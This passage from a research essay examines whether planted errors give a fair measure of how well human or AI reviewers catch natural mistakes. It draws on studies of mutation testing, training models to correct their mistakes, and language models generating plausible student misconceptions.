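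Ordinary software falls in between, because tests can show whether two bugs have similar effects. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* reports that 10 to 76 per cent of the real bugs in one collection had a planted counterpart that behaved similarly, depending on which of four tools did the planting. The collection contains only bugs that programmers had already found and fixed.

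Wu and colleagues found that even nearly full coverage was not enough for models to correct natural mistakes reliably. They trained models on solutions in which a planted error was followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Qwen2.5 learned to recognise all the planted errors and correct 99 per cent of them. It recognised 78 per cent and corrected 40 per cent of natural mistakes made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. A second model, gemma-3, recognised 83 per cent of planted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones. The training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points.

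Wu and colleagues conclude that natural mistakes, unlike planted ones, depend on their context. The planting program chose which steps to alter at random, so it often put a wrong number into a sum that the model could do correctly. The model's own mistakes occur in sums that are hard for it, and it may reach the same wrong answer when it tries again. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural mistake in multiplication, the model repeated the mistake.

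So even an experimenter who planted every kind of natural error could get a misleading catch rate by putting the errors where the reviewer understands the work well. But these were small models dealing with mistakes by near-copies of themselves. A reviewer whose weaknesses differ from those of whoever did the work might find such mistakes much easier to deal with.

### Whether a stronger planter is enough

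A planter who only wants to show that a reviewer is weak doesn't have to conceive of every possible error. One confirmed error that the reviewer misses is enough to establish a gap, and an expert can easily plant errors that a beginner will miss. Showing that a reviewer is good is harder, because the planter has to know which errors will occur in the work being reviewed. If a more capable model did that work, it may contain errors that the planter can't conceive of and the reviewer can't find. When the reviewer is the most capable system available, there may be no stronger planter.

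Even a planter who knows the subject far better than the reviewer may not know what mistakes other people make. Research on multiple-choice tests provides some evidence, because the best wrong options are the answers students reach through real mistakes. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, asked models to write three wrong options for each of 283 mathematics questions, mostly for pupils aged 10 to 13. When GPT-4 reasoned through possible mistakes on its own, 30 per cent of its options matched those written by teachers.

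Two graduate students with teaching experience then rated options for 20 questions from 1 to 5 without being told which were the model's. For how likely real students were to choose them, the best method's options averaged 2.7 and the teachers' options averaged 3.7. For the cube root of 216, one of the model's suggestions was 2163, as if a student had written the small 3 at the end of the number. A student could make that mistake, but the researchers doubted that it was common.

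The match rate probably understates what the models could do. Feng and colleagues looked at 20 questions where none of the options matched and judged that in 14 of them the model's options were plausible and no worse than the teachers'. Some of the teachers' options were just filler that students hardly ever chose.

Some of the shortfall came from mistakes that GPT-4 could produce but did not produce without examples. When the researchers showed it three similar questions with the teachers' wrong options, its match rate rose to 39 per cent. In a test with ChatGPT, most of the benefit of choosing similar examples disappeared when those examples had to come from other topics. An experimenter who wants to help a planter this way therefore needs a collection of known errors on the same topic.

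GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies of other models also found only a limited ability to predict students' mistakes:

- Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, asked open models which wrong option students chose most often. The models were right up to 47.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 35.8 per cent. They did worse than guessing at naming the option that students chose least often.
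- In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played whole classes of students. Their most popular wrong answer was the same as the real students' for 31 to 47 per cent of questions, which was only modestly better than chance.
- *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared how often models and people chose each wrong option in 502 reading questions. The correlation was 0.315.

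All three tasks are easier than planting, because the models could see the wrong options and did not have to invent them. *Take Out Your Calculators* also reports that most models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better than stronger models did, so a more capable planter may not be better at anticipating mistakes. But these studies concern schoolwork, and several tested only open models, so they are not direct evidence of how well the newest models would predict the mistakes of a programmer or a scientist.

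Training can help a model produce the mistakes people make. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, had a model invent a wrong answer, work out what misconception could explain it, then solve the problem again as a student with that misconception. A student who gives 17 as the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, for instance, may think that the range is the largest number. If the second attempt led to the same wrong answer, the example counted for more in training. This raised the share of the model's wrong options that matched expert-written ones by 64.6 per cent, without any examples of human errors. The model evidently had some knowledge of people's mistakes that it did not use at first. But the method favours mistakes that the model can already explain, so it is unlikely to help with those the model cannot conceive of.

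### Adding planters with different gaps

Using several planters widens the range of flaws, but less so if they overlook the same things. Suppose each planter fails to think of 30 per cent of the kinds of natural error. If their gaps are independent, three planters together miss 2.7 per cent. If two thirds of each planter's gaps are common to all three, they still miss just over 20 per cent, and adding a fourth planter of the same sort would hardly lower that figure.

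Different models probably leave out many of the same errors. The nine models on Kohli's panel shared many mistakes, although they were judging sentences rather than planting errors. Combining models with people, or programmers with the customers who use their programs, should produce more new kinds of error than adding another model would.

Experimenters can count the new types of error that each planter contributes. If the fifth planter is still adding types, the list is clearly incomplete. If later planters add none, the list may be complete, or all the planters may have missed the same types.

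A list that people write carefully can also be incomplete. Feng and colleagues wrote 444 explanations of mistakes by hand, which they call extremely time-consuming. GPT-4 then chose from the relevant ones to write its options. Only 27 per cent of these options matched the teachers', fewer than when GPT-4 worked without the list. The researchers think this was because many questions involved mistakes they had not listed, even though all the questions were about basic arithmetic and related topics.

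### Errors that nobody had to conceive

Experimenters can also avoid relying on a planter's imagination by using natural errors that were identified afterwards. These include the failed contest solutions and bugs that an agent introduces while adding a feature. Experimenters usually find both kinds by running tests, so they miss errors that no existing test would expose.

Accidental errors also reflect the weaknesses of whoever makes them. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained ChatGPT to answer the mathematics questions and used its wrong answers as options. Fewer than 4 per cent matched the teachers' options. A model's accidental errors may work very well for testing reviewers of that model's work but poorly for testing reviewers of people's work.

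Undoing an old repair restores an error that someone made and someone later found. This method can supply mistakes that no planter would have invented, but it favours errors that caused visible trouble or were easy to trace. Errors found long after publication or release are especially useful because they got past the original reviewers, but they take years to accumulate, so few will exist for a new kind of work. The well-known ones may also be described in a model reviewer's training data.

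Experimenters can also check a planted set against errors discovered later. They freeze the set, wait for users or later researchers to report natural errors, and have someone judge how many have a planted counterpart. If 18 out of 30 do, the set covers about 60 per cent of the kinds of error that people discovered in that time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75 per cent. This is a fairer test than comparing the set with bugs that were already known, because the planters could not have tailored the set to the later errors. If a reviewer also catches the 18 more often than the other 12, that is direct evidence that the planted catch rate is too high.

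None of these sources includes natural errors that nobody has detected. An experimenter can reduce their number by looking harder, but cannot count the ones that are left. Sometimes one turns up by accident. *Fault-Based Testing* uses one of its authors' own programs, which converts the line endings in text files, to illustrate how planted faults work. They expected a file with two kinds of line ending to distinguish the original from a copy with a planted fault, but the outputs were the same because the original also failed on that file. They had believed the program was correct, and one of them had been using it regularly.
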